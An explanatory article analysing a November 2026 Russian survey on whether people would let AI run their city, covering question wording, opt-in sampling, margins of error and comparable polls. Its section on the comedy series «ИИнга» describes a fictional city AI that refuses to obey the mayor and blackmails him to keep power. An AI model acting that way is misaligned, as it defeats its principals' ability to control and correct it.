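# The November 2026 survey on whether Russians would let AI run their city

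## The survey and the television comedy on the same subject

In November 2026 the Russian film site Kino Mail and the streaming service Start published a survey of almost 6,000 people on their attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI). Half of them use AI daily or several times a week, but 77% would not let it run a city, even if it did the job better than a person.

The respondents' most common fear was that AI would make mistakes, which is a frequent reason for keeping machines away from important decisions. The question about the city was unusual because it supposed an AI that outperforms people, a condition meant to take mistakes out of the comparison. More than three quarters still refused. Some may not have believed that an AI would perform that well. Others may have had an objection that good performance does not answer, for instance that only a person has the right to govern other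 people.

Start also produces a comedy series, «ИИнга» (AInga), about an AI that runs a provincial city better than its mayor. The television channel STS scheduled the first episode for 16 November, one day before news outlets reported the survey.

### Kino Mail and Start

Kino Mail is the film and television section of Mail, a Russian internet portal and email service. Mail belongs to VK, the technology company that also owns the social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki.

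Start is a subscription service with its own production company. Producers from the studio Yellow, Black and White founded it in 2017. Their studio had worked mainly with STS for most of the previous decade, so a Start comedy on STS continues an old partnership. One of Start's early successes, *Better than Us*, also featured an artificial character. It was a science-fiction drama about an android, and Netflix later showed it abroad.

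Mail's sites ran several surveys about AI that autumn, often with a partner. Hi-Tech Mail, the portal's technology section, and the music service KION Music ran one about AI in art. More than half of Russians oppose its use there, according to the headline of CNews' *Более половины россиян против применения ИИ в искусстве* (2026). Hi-Tech Mail and Mail's email service also polled 1,765 people in October 2026. *Россияне рассказали, какие задачи не готовы доверять искусственному интеллекту*, in the Moscow newspaper Вечерняя Москва, reports that they actively used AI for work but preferred to keep personal information and conversations with people close to them away from it. The survey with Start follows the same pattern, with a media site and a consumer brand jointly asking the public about AI.

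### What the respondents answered

The fullest account of the results is Life.ru's *Пользуются, но не доверяют* (2026) ("They use it but do not trust it"), which the news site published on 17 November. Life.ru receives funding from Russia's Ministry of Digital Development. Its article follows Kino Mail's own, which has the same opening words in its title and continues "what Russians really think about AI". These are the figures that Life.ru reported:

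| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | Daily | 22% |
| | Several times a week | 28% |
| | At least once a month | 13% |
| | Never | 37% |
| Purpose of use | Work | 27% |
| | Household tasks | 24% |
| | Advice on personal matters | 21% |
| General attitude | Wary of AI | 46% |
| Fears | Errors and invented facts | 38% |
| | Safety of personal data | 21% |
| | Large technical failures and excessive control by algorithms | 18% |
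| | Losing work because of AI | 15% |
| Would not entrust to AI | Choice of a partner | 25% |
| | Important life decisions | 24% |
| | Health | 21% |
| | Personal finances | 18% |
| City management | Would not entrust it to AI, even if AI did it better than a person | 77% |
| Objectivity | AI can decide more objectively than a person in some disputed situations | 52% |
| Digital double | Frightened by the idea of having one | 68% |

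The first two rows together make up the half whom Life.ru describes as using AI regularly, so a regular user in this survey is someone who uses AI at least several times a week. A separate survey on paying for AI-based education, reported in CNews' *Россияне не готовы платить за образовательные продукты, созданные на базе ИИ* (2026), also puts regular use at 50%. Daily use varies more between surveys. Шафирко (2026), in *Аналитики раскрыли, сколько россиян ежедневно используют ИИ*, a report for the broadcaster Vesti, cites a survey by the online marketplace Ozon in which 32% of respondents used AI services at least once a day, rising to 45% among those aged 18 to 25.

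Work is the most common purpose by a small margin. About a fifth of the respondents take personal problems to AI, nearly as many as use it around the house. (The three shares add up to more than the 63% who use AI at all, so either people could choose several purposes or the percentages refer to users only.) A similar share, 24%, would not entrust important life decisions to AI. The same person could give both answers, since someone can ask a chatbot whether to leave a job without following its advice.

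Fear of false information is well ahead of the other fears, at 38%, and fear of losing one's job comes last. Excessive control by algorithms is the fear most obviously relevant to city government. Life.ru reports it together with large technical failures and gives one figure, 18%, which could mean either that a single answer covered both or that each drew 18%. In the first case, the figure combines two quite different fears, such as a power cut caused by faulty software and a city that watches its residents too closely.

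Three times as many respondents objected to an AI running a city (77%) as named the choice of a partner as something they would keep from AI (25%). This gap probably reflects the form of the question more than a real difference in attitudes. The four shares on the list add up to 88%, which would fit a question that made each respondent name one matter, with less popular answers making up the rest. In that case, the 25% are the people who put the choice of a partner first, and many others could object to it as well. The Ozon survey produced higher figures on similar subjects. Шафирко reported that 35% did not trust AI with personal and life questions, 34% would not consult it on health, and 33% ruled it out for large purchases and financial matters, with the same share for relationships and family.

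Of the Kino Mail and Start respondents, 52% accept that AI can sometimes reach a more objective decision than a person in a dispute. If this figure and the 77% who would not let AI manage a city both refer to the whole sample, at least 29% of respondents must have given both answers, since the two shares add up to 129%. These answers can be consistent, because the question about objectivity concerned only "some" disputes, and running a city also involves choices with no neutral answer, such as whether to spend money on a tram line or on kindergartens.

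The digital double in the last row of the table is an AI copy of a person that would talk to others and work in its owner's place. It frightens 68%, almost as many as would refuse to let AI run their city. According to the headline of *59% россиян считают, что персональные ИИ-двойники появятся в РФ через пять лет* (2026), published on 16 November by the advertising trade site Sostav.ru, 59% of Russians expect personal AI doubles in the country in five years. One in three in that poll would like a digital copy to be a neutral assistant, which is a smaller role than standing in for its owner.

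### The wording of the city question

Life.ru paraphrases the question about the city rather than quoting it, and does not say when the interviews took place or how Kino Mail and Start found their respondents. Readers have only the sentence in which Life.ru reports the result, and several of its words are ambiguous.

The Russian for city management is *upravlenie gorodom*. *Upravlenie* can mean controlling a machine, managing a firm or administering a state, and neither the headline nor the text of the article narrows it down. City management could mean anything from running the traffic lights to holding the mayor's powers, and a respondent might welcome AI for one and reject it for the other. Life.ru chose the stronger reading for its full title, which is about why Russians do not want to hand AI *vlast*, or power. Russian also has no articles, and the phrase has no possessive, so respondents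 could think of their own city or of cities in general.

The 77% "are not ready" (*ne gotovy*) to entrust the city to AI. In Russian, as in English, this is often a polite way of saying "unwilling", but it can also mean that someone would rather wait a few years. The article does not divide the other 23% into people who would accept an AI in charge and people who could not say.

### Artificial intelligence, neural networks and the two roles

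Russian journalists use "artificial intelligence" and *neiroset*, "neural network", interchangeably. Life.ru uses "neural networks" in its headline figure and both terms in its first sentence. To an engineer, a neural network is one kind of AI among several, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large number of numerical settings. In everyday Russian, though, *neiroset* has become the usual name for chatbots and image generators. People using Yandex Browser searched for *neiroset* 3.8 million times in September 2024 and for "artificial intelligence" 798,000 times, according to *От фантастики к реальности* (2024), a bulletin from ИСИЭЗ НИУ ВШЭ, a research institute at Moscow's Higher School of Economics.

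Russia's official definition of AI covers much more than chatbots. The national AI strategy, as given in *Технологии искусственного интеллекта в государственном и муниципальном управлении* (2026), a set of Moscow State University slides on AI in public administration, defines AI as a set of technologies that can imitate human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions without a predefined algorithm. On specific tasks, the results should be at least comparable with those of human intellectual work. A system that learns to time traffic lights from camera images could meet this definition even if no one ever talks to it.

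The gap affects both halves of the survey. Some of the 37% who said they never use AI probably rely on it every day in a navigation app or a spam filter without counting it as AI. Someone who knows AI mainly as a chatbot that invents facts may have pictured that chatbot running the city, whereas a city engineer would think of forecasting software.

A further distinction is whether the AI acts as an adviser or a decision-maker. An adviser proposes options or analysis and a person decides, while a decision-maker's choice takes effect without a person having to approve it. After a night of snow, for example, an AI adviser ranks the streets by urgency, and an official changes the list if necessary and sends out the ploughs. An AI decision-maker sends the ploughs itself. The official may still be able to call them back, but a street the AI leaves out stays uncleared unless somebody notices and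 steps in.

Other pollsters asked the public about this distinction directly in the same month. The bank Sber and the media company Rambler&Co asked respondents what role AI should have in important matters such as medicine and finance. According to В городе N's *80% россиян считают, что ИИ должен советовать человеку, а не решать* (2026), the options were that AI could help a person without deciding for them, take over simple tasks and leave complex ones to people, or decide independently if someone had checked its reliability. Lenta.ru's *Россияне оценили уровень доверия к ИИ* (2026) reported that Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail, the portal's science section, likewise found that Russians see AI mainly as an assistant under human control.

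The Kino Mail and Start question, as Life.ru paraphrases it, mentions neither role. "Entrusting" the management of a city to AI sounds much closer to the decision-maker role. The comparison with how well a person would do the job also suggests that role, because it puts the AI in that person's place. But a respondent who pictured an AI helping the mayor's staff could have answered the same question.

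### The comedy «ИИнга»

The title of the series, *ИИнга*, combines ИИ, the Russian abbreviation for AI, with the woman's name Inga. In the story, it stands for "Artificial Intelligence of the Novopravdinsk City Administration". Novopravdinsk is a fictional provincial city, and its mayor, Aleksandr Shchupkin, is a brilliant cynic who relies on informal understandings and shady schemes. *Вышел трейлер сериала «ИИнга»*, an article on the trailer's release from the film site Фильм Про, describes the plot at some length.

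Yura, a local programmer, offers the city administration a trial of his AI model, which appears on screen as a real schoolteacher, Inga Petrovna. When the mayor goes on holiday, the AI temporarily takes his place and begins to govern honestly and effectively, with some help from the teacher. It can calculate the regional budget in a second, and it monitors roads and crime around the clock and analyses how well the administration's employees work. When the mayor returns, the AI refuses to obey him and threatens to release compromising material. He has to cooperate with it and with the real Inga Petrovna, and gradually warms to both. A local businessman dislikes the changes because his plans are incompatible with transparency.

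According to 24СМИ's *Эти сериалы точно оценят Водолеи* (2026), a list of series recommended to people born under Aquarius, the mayor wants the AI to help him report to his superiors so that he can go away. He has no plan to give up power. While he is gone, the AI puts the city in order and gathers the evidence against him. Its knowledge of the city's affairs makes it a good administrator and also gives it power over the mayor.

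Anatoly Koliev directed the 17-episode series. Andrei Merzlikin plays the mayor, and Tatyana Babenkova plays both the teacher and the AI. Московская правда's *СТС покажет «ИИнгу»* (2026), published six days before the premiere, lists more of the AI's work. The AI identifies 1,437 problems in the city and sets about fixing them. It checks the water in the lake, takes on stalled building projects and eventually foils an attempt on the mayor's life.

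The screenwriters, Aleksandr Danilov and Roman Angelin, told the newspaper that similar cases already exist, and mentioned Albania's AI minister. They were interested in what an AI could repair in a provincial city and how it might educate the mayor, and they consider the AI to be the mayor's "lost conscience". The AI is honest and efficient, but it starts out without empathy and follows its instructions to the letter, and the corrupt mayor teaches it about human nature.

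Merzlikin's comments on his own use of AI would fit among the survey answers. He told Московская правда that AI only sometimes helps him find information and replaces nothing in his life, but that neural networks have become part of the foundation of his teenage children's lives. Babenkova argued in 24СМИ that the more people use neural networks, the more they want to deal with other people and their live reactions.

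### How closely the question matches the plot

The survey question could almost summarize the first part of the story. In both, an AI takes over a person's job in running a whole city and does it better. The question about the digital double also has a loose counterpart in the series, where the AI, AInga, looks like a living teacher, Inga Petrovna. The double in the survey would work in place of its owner, whereas AInga does the mayor's job.

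As Life.ru reports it, the question leaves out the second part of the story and mentions neither blackmail nor an AI that refuses to give authority back. This is a large omission if the aim is to learn how people feel about an AI like the one in the series. During the holiday, AInga acts as decision-maker with the mayor's consent, and he presumably expects to end the arrangement when he returns. Afterwards it keeps that role against his will. A person could accept the first situation and be appalled by the second, and the 77% may include people who imagined either.

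The comedy and the survey also compare AI with different kinds of people. In the comedy, AI replaces a particular official who lives off shady schemes, so the audience has good reason to side with it. The survey compares AI with "a person" and doesn't describe that person's character. If Kino Mail and Start had asked about replacing a corrupt mayor, fewer people might well have refused, but the published figures don't test this.

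STS scheduled the premiere for 16 November, and Life.ru published the survey results the following afternoon. Start was involved in both the series and the survey. Life.ru does not mention the series in its article or describe the survey as promotion for it. It also does not say whether the respondents answered before or after the first episode, or whether any of them had seen the trailer. If any had, some may have been thinking of a blackmailing AI when they were asked about a competent one.

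## What the 77% figure can and cannot show

Life.ru opened its article by saying that more than three quarters of Russians are not ready to entrust the management of a city to AI. The survey supports that statement only if the respondents had similar attitudes to AI as other Russians and all understood the question in roughly the same way.

### Opt-in and probability samples

Pollsters who want to describe a whole country usually try to get a probability sample. They select people at random from the population, for example by dialling random telephone numbers, so that each person has a known chance of selection. Many people hang up, and they may differ from those who stay on the line, but nobody can volunteer to join. An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to take part, for instance by answering a poll on a website, so each person's chance of being included is unknown.

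The Kino Mail and Start sample was probably opt-in. Life.ru does not describe the method, but Lenta.ru reported that Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail ran their October survey on the Nauka Mail portal, where more than 2,700 people answered. Kino Mail belongs to the same group of sites and already has a film audience, so a poll on its pages could collect 6,000 answers at very little cost. A survey of 6,000 randomly chosen people would be several times the size of an ordinary national poll.

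If Kino Mail did recruit in this way, the sample left out everyone who does not use the internet and nearly everyone who does not read about films and series online. It also over-represented visitors interested enough in AI to answer a series of questions about it. Some of them are presumably enthusiasts and others dislike AI, so it is hard to guess which way this skewed the result. The poll did not attract only enthusiasts, since 37% of respondents never use AI.

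Pollsters can correct some imbalances if they know their respondents' ages, sexes and regions. Life.ru writes about "Russians" without giving any of these details or mentioning any correction. Вечерняя Москва did the same with the October survey by Mail's email service and Hi-Tech Mail.

### The margin of error

A sample of 6,000 is large, and if it were random the result would be very precise. The margin of error is the range within which chance alone would move a result from a random sample. At the usual 95% level, the formula is:

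1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave the answer and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.77 and n = 6,000, the fraction under the root is 0.1771 ÷ 6,000, or about 0.00003. Its square root is about 0.0054, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0106, or 1.1 percentage points. A random sample of this size would put the national share between about 76% and 78%. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true figure.

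A random sample of 1,000 people with the same result would have a margin of error of 2.6 points, so the other 5,000 respondents reduce it by only 1.5 points.

The formula measures only the error due to chance in a random sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 77% of the visitors to a film site would refuse an AI-run city but only 65% of all Russians would. A poll of 6,000 visitors would come out close to 77%, and a poll of six million even closer, but both would be about 12 points too high for the country as a whole.

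### Reweighting by AI use

Pollsters try to reduce this kind of error by weighting, which means counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily and answers from overrepresented groups less heavily. AI use is an obvious variable to weight by here, because people who use AI several times a week may well feel differently about it from people who never use it.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 70% of regular users and 84% of everyone else refuse to let AI run the city. Half of the sample are regular users, so the overall result is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 84, which is 77%. Suppose also that regular users make up 65% of the population. The pollster then counts each regular user as 1.3 people (65 ÷ 50) and each other respondent as 0.7 (35 ÷ 50). The corrected result is 0.65 × 70 + 0.35 × 84, or about 75%.

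The sample had far too few regular users, but the correction moved the result by only two points because the two groups in the example are not very far apart. Whatever the true share of regular users, the corrected figure must be between 70% and 84%. A wider gap would make the correction matter more. Life.ru does not break down the 77% by how often people use AI, so readers cannot repeat the calculation with the survey's own figures.

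### How many Russians use AI

The correction also needs a reliable figure for AI use in the whole population, and the surveys disagree. CNews reported the 50% figure, which matches Kino Mail's, from a study by the research company Magram MR. Румянцева (2026), in *Исследование: каждый третий россиянин пользуется ИИ ежедневно*, an article for the broadcaster RT, gives the sample for the Ozon survey of daily use. The business news agency Прайм (2026), in *Исследование показало, сколько россиян используют ИИ на работе*, reported a study by the telecoms company MTS that covered only large cities. *Practice vs. Panic*, by the research company ROMIR, gives the lowest figures. It summarises ROMIR's second annual study with the Higher School of Economics, which probably dates from 2025 because the first wave was in 2024.

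| Survey | Reported by | People covered | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kino Mail and Start | Life.ru | Almost 6,000 respondents | Daily use | 22% |
| | | | Use several times a week or more | 50% |
| Magram MR | CNews | Russian citizens | Regular use | 50% |
| Ozon | Румянцева | Over 1,000 people aged 18 to 55 | Use at least once a day | 32% |
| MTS | Прайм | Residents of large cities | Use of generative AI at work | 65% |
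| ROMIR and the Higher School of Economics | ROMIR | Participants in the second wave | Any use | 39.2% |
| | | | Regular use | 17.3% |

Age could account for much of the gap in daily use, though the ages of Kino Mail's respondents are unknown. Ozon's respondents were no older than 55. If a third of Kino Mail's respondents were over 55 and hardly any of them used AI every day, a rate of 32% among the rest would come to about 21% overall, close to Kino Mail's 22%. The MTS figure is high partly because it leaves out small towns and villages, where fewer people do office work.

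The two 50% figures may not be fully independent, which would weaken the support they give each other. CNews lists Nauka Mail alongside Magram MR in its article's keywords, so one of Mail's own sites may have had a part in that survey too. Magram MR may also have defined regular use more loosely than Kino Mail did, for example by counting people who use a chatbot once a week.

ROMIR's 17.3% is hard to reconcile with either. *Информационные технологии в восприятии россиян* (2024), the slides on the first wave, describes a standardised questionnaire that respondents filled in online, so internet access does not explain the gap. Time explains some of it. Regular use more than doubled between the two waves, from 7.7% to 17.3%, and ROMIR followed 81.2% of the earlier respondents, so a change in who took part can explain only a little of the rise. If regular use had doubled again by late 2026,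 it would have reached about 35%, still well short of half.

People's idea of AI may also have changed. According to ROMIR, Russians now often use "artificial intelligence" to mean information technology in general. Someone who uses the term this way would report more AI use than someone who takes it to mean only chatbots.

The wide disagreement over how many people use AI matters fairly little for the 77% figure. If the share of regular users is ROMIR's 17.3%, the invented refusal rates of 70% and 84% give an overall rate of about 82%. If the share is 65%, they give 75%, a difference of only seven points.

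### Errors that weighting leaves in place

Weighting can correct only for differences that the pollster measured. It assumes that, within each group, the people who answered think like those who did not. In the invented example, 70% of regular users in the sample refuse, as do 84% of the others. Suppose that people who dislike the idea of AI in power were much more likely to click on the poll, and that the true shares who would refuse are 50% and 64%. The correction would still produce 75%, because it changes how much each group counts but not the answers within it. The true figure would be 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 64, or about 55%. If the poll had mainly attracted people who find the idea of an AI mayor amusing, the corrected figure would be too low.

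To remove the error, Kino Mail would need to know how strongly each respondent felt about AI before seeing the poll, and how strongly the rest of the country feels. No census collects that information, and knowing more about the respondents' ages or regions would not necessarily help.

Mercer and Lau (2023), in the Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, measured such errors in the United States by checking three opt-in samples and three panels of randomly recruited people against 28 reliable benchmarks, mostly from government surveys. After weighting, the opt-in results were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average and the random-panel results by 2.6. The opt-in errors were largest among young adults and Hispanic adults.

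Some people in opt-in surveys answer carelessly or make things up, which is part of the problem. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people and Hispanic adults* (2024), a later Pew article by Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter, describes a test in which 12% of respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

A large sample does not guarantee an accurate survey. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examines a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 responses a week. Facebook invited the users at random, but only a small minority replied. In May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points, even though its organisers had weighted the answers by age and sex. A survey with about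 1,000 respondents and more careful recruitment was much more accurate.

These studies checked answers about facts, such as whether someone had received a vaccine. Attitudes are harder to check because there is no official record of what people think, but the errors in these studies still give a sense of scale. If most Russians were willing to let AI run a city, the 77% would be at least 27 points too high, a considerably larger error than the one in the vaccine survey. A majority of Russians would therefore probably give the same answer to the same question. The exact share is much less certain, and 70% or 85% would not be surprising.

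### Russians' trust in polls

Polls also depend on people being willing to answer honestly, and Russians have become more sceptical of polls. *Глава ВЦИОМа пожаловался, что три четверти россиян не верят в его опросы* (The Moscow Times Russian service, 2026) reports figures that Valery Fedorov, head of the state-funded pollster VCIOM (the Russian Public Opinion Research Center), presented in November 2026. VCIOM's index of trust in opinion surveys fell from 43% in 2005 to 34% in 2023 and 25% in 2026.

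The headline's claim that three quarters of Russians do not believe VCIOM's own polls goes somewhat further than the data. The index concerns surveys in general, and pollsters often build an index by combining several answers, so a value of 25% may not mean that exactly a quarter of people trust polls.

Fedorov also said that 37% of the critics accused survey respondents of lying, 25% thought that polls have no influence on the authorities' unpopular decisions, and 20% considered the final results incorrect. Nevertheless, 87% of Russians consider the pollsters' work necessary.

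VCIOM used a survey to measure distrust of surveys, so its result leaves out people who refuse to answer pollsters because they distrust them. Real trust is therefore probably lower than the index. The same people would be missing from Kino Mail's sample. Their absence could raise or lower the 77%, depending on whether people who distrust polls also distrust AI, and nobody has published figures on that. A poll on a film site may cause less suspicion than a call from a state-funded pollster. But a question about who should run the city is closer to politics than one about digital doubles, so some respondents might hesitate to say they prefer a machine to the present mayor.

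### The percentages on private life

Life.ru describes the private matters in the survey as ones that people are especially reluctant to hand to AI, but the shares range only from 18% for personal finances to 25% for the choice of a partner. The four shares add up to 88%, so each respondent could probably name only one matter.

Ozon's respondents could choose more than one answer, according to Румянцева, so the percentages for the four areas they most often kept from AI add up to 135%. Only 11% were ready to use AI fully in every area of life.

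The answers could also total 88% if people were allowed to tick several and many ticked none. But if those who objected to anything ticked two matters on average, they would make up only 44% of the sample. The other 56% would have no objection to an AI choosing their partner, running their finances or making decisions about their health, which is hard to believe when 46% of the sample are wary of AI and 77% would not let it run their city.

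Respondents may also have chosen only one fear each. The percentages for fears add up to 92% if technical failures and excessive control were a single answer option. If they were two options, the total is 110%, which would mean that people could choose several. The reported purposes of use also fit single answers if only AI users received that question. They add up to 72%, and the rest could be purposes that Life.ru did not list. The 27% who mainly use AI for work would then be 27% of users, or about 17% of all respondents.

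Life.ru does not give the answer format, so none of this proves how Kino Mail designed the question. But if people could pick only one area, the percentages are not refusal rates. If every respondent objected to AI in all four areas and had no strong preference among them, the answers would split into four shares of about 25% each, not far from what Kino Mail found. The true share who would refuse to let AI choose their partner could be anything from 25% to nearly everyone. The survey therefore cannot show that Russians object more to AI running their city than to AI making decisions in their private lives.

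### What respondents had to imagine

The question about the city would be hard to interpret even with a perfect sample, because "city management" covers both traffic lights and the mayor's powers. VCIOM's *Город с приставкой «техно»* (2026), a survey on city technology including delivery robots and smart traffic lights, found that respondents were strongly interested in the technological development of their own cities. It also found a marked gap between what residents expect and what their cities have.

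Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of Kino Mail's respondents thought of traffic lights and similar systems, and 60% of them refused. The other half thought of the mayor's office, and 94% of them refused. The overall refusal rate would be 77%, which describes neither group. A mayor who read it as the level of opposition to smart traffic lights would be misled, as would one who concluded that almost a quarter of residents would accept an AI as mayor.

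The meaning of a refusal depends on whether the respondent accepted the condition that AI would do the job better than a person. Refusal is a stronger statement from those who accepted it, because they would be giving up a better-run city. Respondents who doubted it, perhaps because they had just named errors as their main fear, were refusing the AI they know.

"Better" also depends on the standard used. If an AI repaired roads faster but closed a library that few people visit, residents would disagree about whether the city was better run. Some respondents may have refused because they did not trust whoever would judge the AI's performance. If the questionnaire used the same "even if" as Life.ru's summary, the wording may also have encouraged refusal, because "Would you refuse, even if it did better?" sounds like a test of how firmly people object. Asking "Would you agree if it did better?"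 would invite them to consider the benefits.

The pollster could separate some of these effects by asking a random half of the respondents about an AI that runs the city, and the other half about an AI that runs it better than a person. If 90% refused in the first group and 77% in the second, the promise of better results would have persuaded 13% of people. If 77% refused in both, the promise would have made no difference. Life.ru reports only one version of the question, so the survey cannot show how much performance matters.

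The reported question also lacks a middle option. Unless Life.ru left out part of the results, respondents who were undecided, or who would accept some uses of AI in city government but not others, had to give a general yes or no. *Опрос показал, насколько россияне доверяют ИИ* (РИА Новости, 2026) reports a July survey by Ozon in which more than half of Russians trusted AI, almost a third were neutral and one in ten distrusted it. If the neutral respondents had been forced to choose a side, the share that distrusts AI could have been anywhere from a tenth to about two fifths of the sample.

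A yes-or-no question doesn't show how much AI involvement people would accept. The Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail survey offered several degrees of it for private messages. Lenta.ru reported that 47% wanted a person to write such messages without AI, 34% would let AI correct or improve a text, and 10% would send a message that AI had written if they could check it first. Fewer than 1% accepted fully automatic replies. If the pollsters had asked only whether people would entrust their correspondence to AI, between 47% and 91% could have refused, depending on how the people in between understood "entrust". The city question has the same weakness, and the gap could be just as wide, since В городе N reported that 80% of respondents in the Sber and Rambler&Co survey wanted AI to help with important matters without making the decision.

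## Other Russian surveys of 2026: AI as adviser or as decision-maker

In 2026 VCIOM also gave its respondents the option of AI as an adviser, and they chose it about as often as Sber and Rambler&Co's respondents did. Almost nobody wanted AI to make important decisions alone. But when pollsters asked only whether people trust AI, majorities said they did.

### VCIOM on ethics and the final decision

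VCIOM telephoned a probability sample of 1,600 adults on 3 July 2026 and published the results on 27 July in *Этика искусственного интеллекта* (2026) ("The ethics of artificial intelligence"). The pollster draws landline and mobile numbers at random from a complete list of those in use in Russia, according to *Мониторинг мнений* (2026), a digest in VCIOM's research journal. РИА Новости put the margin of error at no more than 2.5 percentage points.

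Of these respondents, 82% wanted AI only as a helper that may propose options while a person makes the decision, which is almost exactly the adviser role. The accounts differ on what the question covered. РИА Новости and VCIOM's own summary mention no limit, but Козлова's *ВЦИОМ: треть россиян не верит в способность ИИ принимать этичные решения* (2026), a report for the technology site iXBT.com, says that it concerned human life and health. The VCIOM expert Oleg Mavrin's comment in Латун's *Никакой морали* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Российская газета, fits this narrower version. He said that the majority insists on a person as the last resort where mistakes have especially serious consequences. If Козлова is right, the 82% applies more directly to hospitals than to city halls, since someone could want a doctor to make the final decision on an operation and still let software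 set the bus timetable.

VCIOM also asked whether AI can make decisions that follow ethical and moral norms. 6% thought it can today, 19% expected it to within five years, and 34% thought it never will. The remaining 41% presumably expected it later or could not say. Mavrin told Российская газета that eight in ten do not believe algorithms can act ethically. He was probably counting everyone who thinks AI cannot do so yet, including the 19% who expect it to within five years, so his phrase makes the disbelief sound more permanent than it is.

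Some people want humans to decide even if AI can do so ethically. A quarter of the sample (6% plus 19%) thought AI can already decide ethically or will be able to within five years, and 82% wanted AI only as a helper. If everyone was asked both questions, at least 7% of respondents must have given both answers, because the shares add up to 107%. The share who would still want only a helper if AI could decide ethically may be smaller, since some respondents could have had today's AI in mind when they chose the helper.

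Mavrin explained the results by saying that neural networks almost always outperform people at narrow, well-defined tasks but cannot bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. This objection would apply even to an AI that ran a city better than a person. Residents can vote a mayor out or take one to court, and it is unclear what either would mean for a program. The respondents themselves may have had other reasons.

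Asked where AI belongs, 67% of respondents wanted it only in some areas of life, 19% wanted it everywhere, and 9% opposed its use in principle. Support for using it everywhere was higher among men (24%) and millennials (27–29%). The overall shares have hardly changed since 2023, when they were 67%, 18% and 11%. Regular use more than doubled between ROMIR's two surveys in that period, so familiarity does not seem to have made Russians want AI in more areas.

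(VCIOM also found that 77% want labels on products, images and decisions made with AI. It is a coincidence that this is the same percentage as in the Kino Mail and Start survey.)

VCIOM's state funding matters because the state both promotes AI and regulates it. РИА Новости reported on 26 July that President Putin had signed a law regulating AI, and VCIOM published its survey the next day. Public demand for human control and labels makes regulation easier to justify. But the government also wanted the industry to grow. *Большая часть населения России поддерживает развитие ИИ* (Карпенко, 2026), a report for Vesti, mentions a revised version of the government's AI bill that moved from strict supervision towards stimulating the industry. It is therefore hard to say which survey result would have suited the state best.

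### Sber and Rambler&Co on proven reliability

Sber and Rambler&Co ran their survey from 13 to 18 November 2026, the same week Life.ru reported the figures from Kino Mail and Start. В городе N reported that more than 2,000 internet users answered it on Rambler's sites. The sample was therefore almost certainly opt-in.

Besides the 80% who wanted AI only to help with important matters such as medicine or finance, 13% would give AI simple tasks and leave complex ones to people. Only 2% would let it decide independently, and only if somebody had checked its reliability. The other 5% presumably gave no opinion.

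The 80% is very close to VCIOM's 82%, although one pollster dialled random numbers and the other surveyed visitors to a group of websites. So an opt-in survey does not always give a distorted picture of attitudes to AI. The match is weaker evidence about the 77% who would not entrust a city to AI, because Kino Mail and Start asked a different question and reached a different audience.

The 2% is more relevant to the city question. Kino Mail and Start asked people to suppose that AI does the job better than a person, while Sber asked them to suppose that AI had passed a reliability check. Both conditions are meant to remove the fear of errors. Hardly anyone in the Sber survey then chose the decision-maker role, whereas 23% of the Kino Mail and Start respondents did not refuse to hand over the city. The answer options could explain much of this difference. Someone who likes AI but wants a person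 to stay involved had a suitable option in the Sber survey, but may have said yes in the other survey because no answer was closer to their view.

Sber also asked what would increase people's trust in neural networks:

| What would increase trust | Share |
|---|---|
| Being able to turn to a live specialist at any moment | 37% |
| AI explaining the reasons for its answers | 25% |
| Published results of independent checks | 24% |
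| Developers speaking openly about how their models work and improve | 14% |

These shares add up to exactly 100%, so respondents probably had to choose one answer. The shares also leave out people whose trust nothing would increase, though there must have been some, since 43% of respondents expect neural networks to make life harder within five years.

The most popular choice was access to a human, well ahead of evidence that the AI works. This preference is practical, because even if an independent check shows that a system is right in 98 cases out of 100, a patient or borrower who may be one of the other two needs someone who can review the case. Residents of a city run by AI would need the same if the AI refused them a permit or stopped their bus.

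More trust in AI would not necessarily make people willing to let it decide. Asked what would increase their trust, 24% of respondents chose independent checks, but only 2% would let a checked AI decide important matters. If everyone answered both questions, at least 22% would trust AI more after such checks but still not let it decide those matters.

People can also expect AI to be very useful in areas where they want a person to decide. Medicine was one of Sber's two examples of an important matter, and 27% of respondents named it as the area where AI will be most useful, because it could help diagnose illness faster and more accurately. Only science ranked higher, at 30%, and the development of cities and transport came third, at 13%.

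Sber develops its own AI models and holds AI Journey, the international conference that the survey preceded. When Sber asked how people would like to improve their AI skills, 12% chose the option of specialist conferences such as AI Journey. Sber also sells AI assistants, so a public that wants AI as a helper is convenient for it. The 2% figure and the finding that so many expect a harder life are less convenient, which makes it unlikely that Sber published only flattering results.

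### VCIOM and Pew on governing the country

In May 2026 VCIOM repeated questions that the Pew Research Center had asked in the United States. It published the comparison in June as *ИИ, который тревожит (американцев) и воодушевляет (россиян)* (2026) ("The AI that worries Americans and excites Russians"). Of VCIOM's questions, the one about governing the country is the closest to the November survey's question about running a city.

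VCIOM surveyed 1,600 adults from its online panel on 9 and 10 May. It recruits panel members during its random telephone surveys, so they are a probability sample, but only of internet users. Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, according to Прайм. The table combines figures from VCIOM, Прайм and *Русские искусственного интеллекта боятся меньше американцев* (2026), an article in the weekly Аргументы недели.

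| Answer | Russians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI | 25% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 47% | 37% |
| Excited about AI | 21% | 10% |
| Consider themselves informed about AI | 59% | 47% |
| Use AI almost constantly | 19% | 5% |
| Rate its benefits for society as high | 41% | 25% |
| Rate its risks as high | 52% | 57% |
| Would think worse of a treatment plan if AI drew it up | 44% | 45% |
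| Would think worse of news articles if AI wrote them | 45% | 56% |
| Would think worse of a candidate whose speech AI wrote | 68% | 71% |
| Allow AI no place in governing the country | 59% | 60% |

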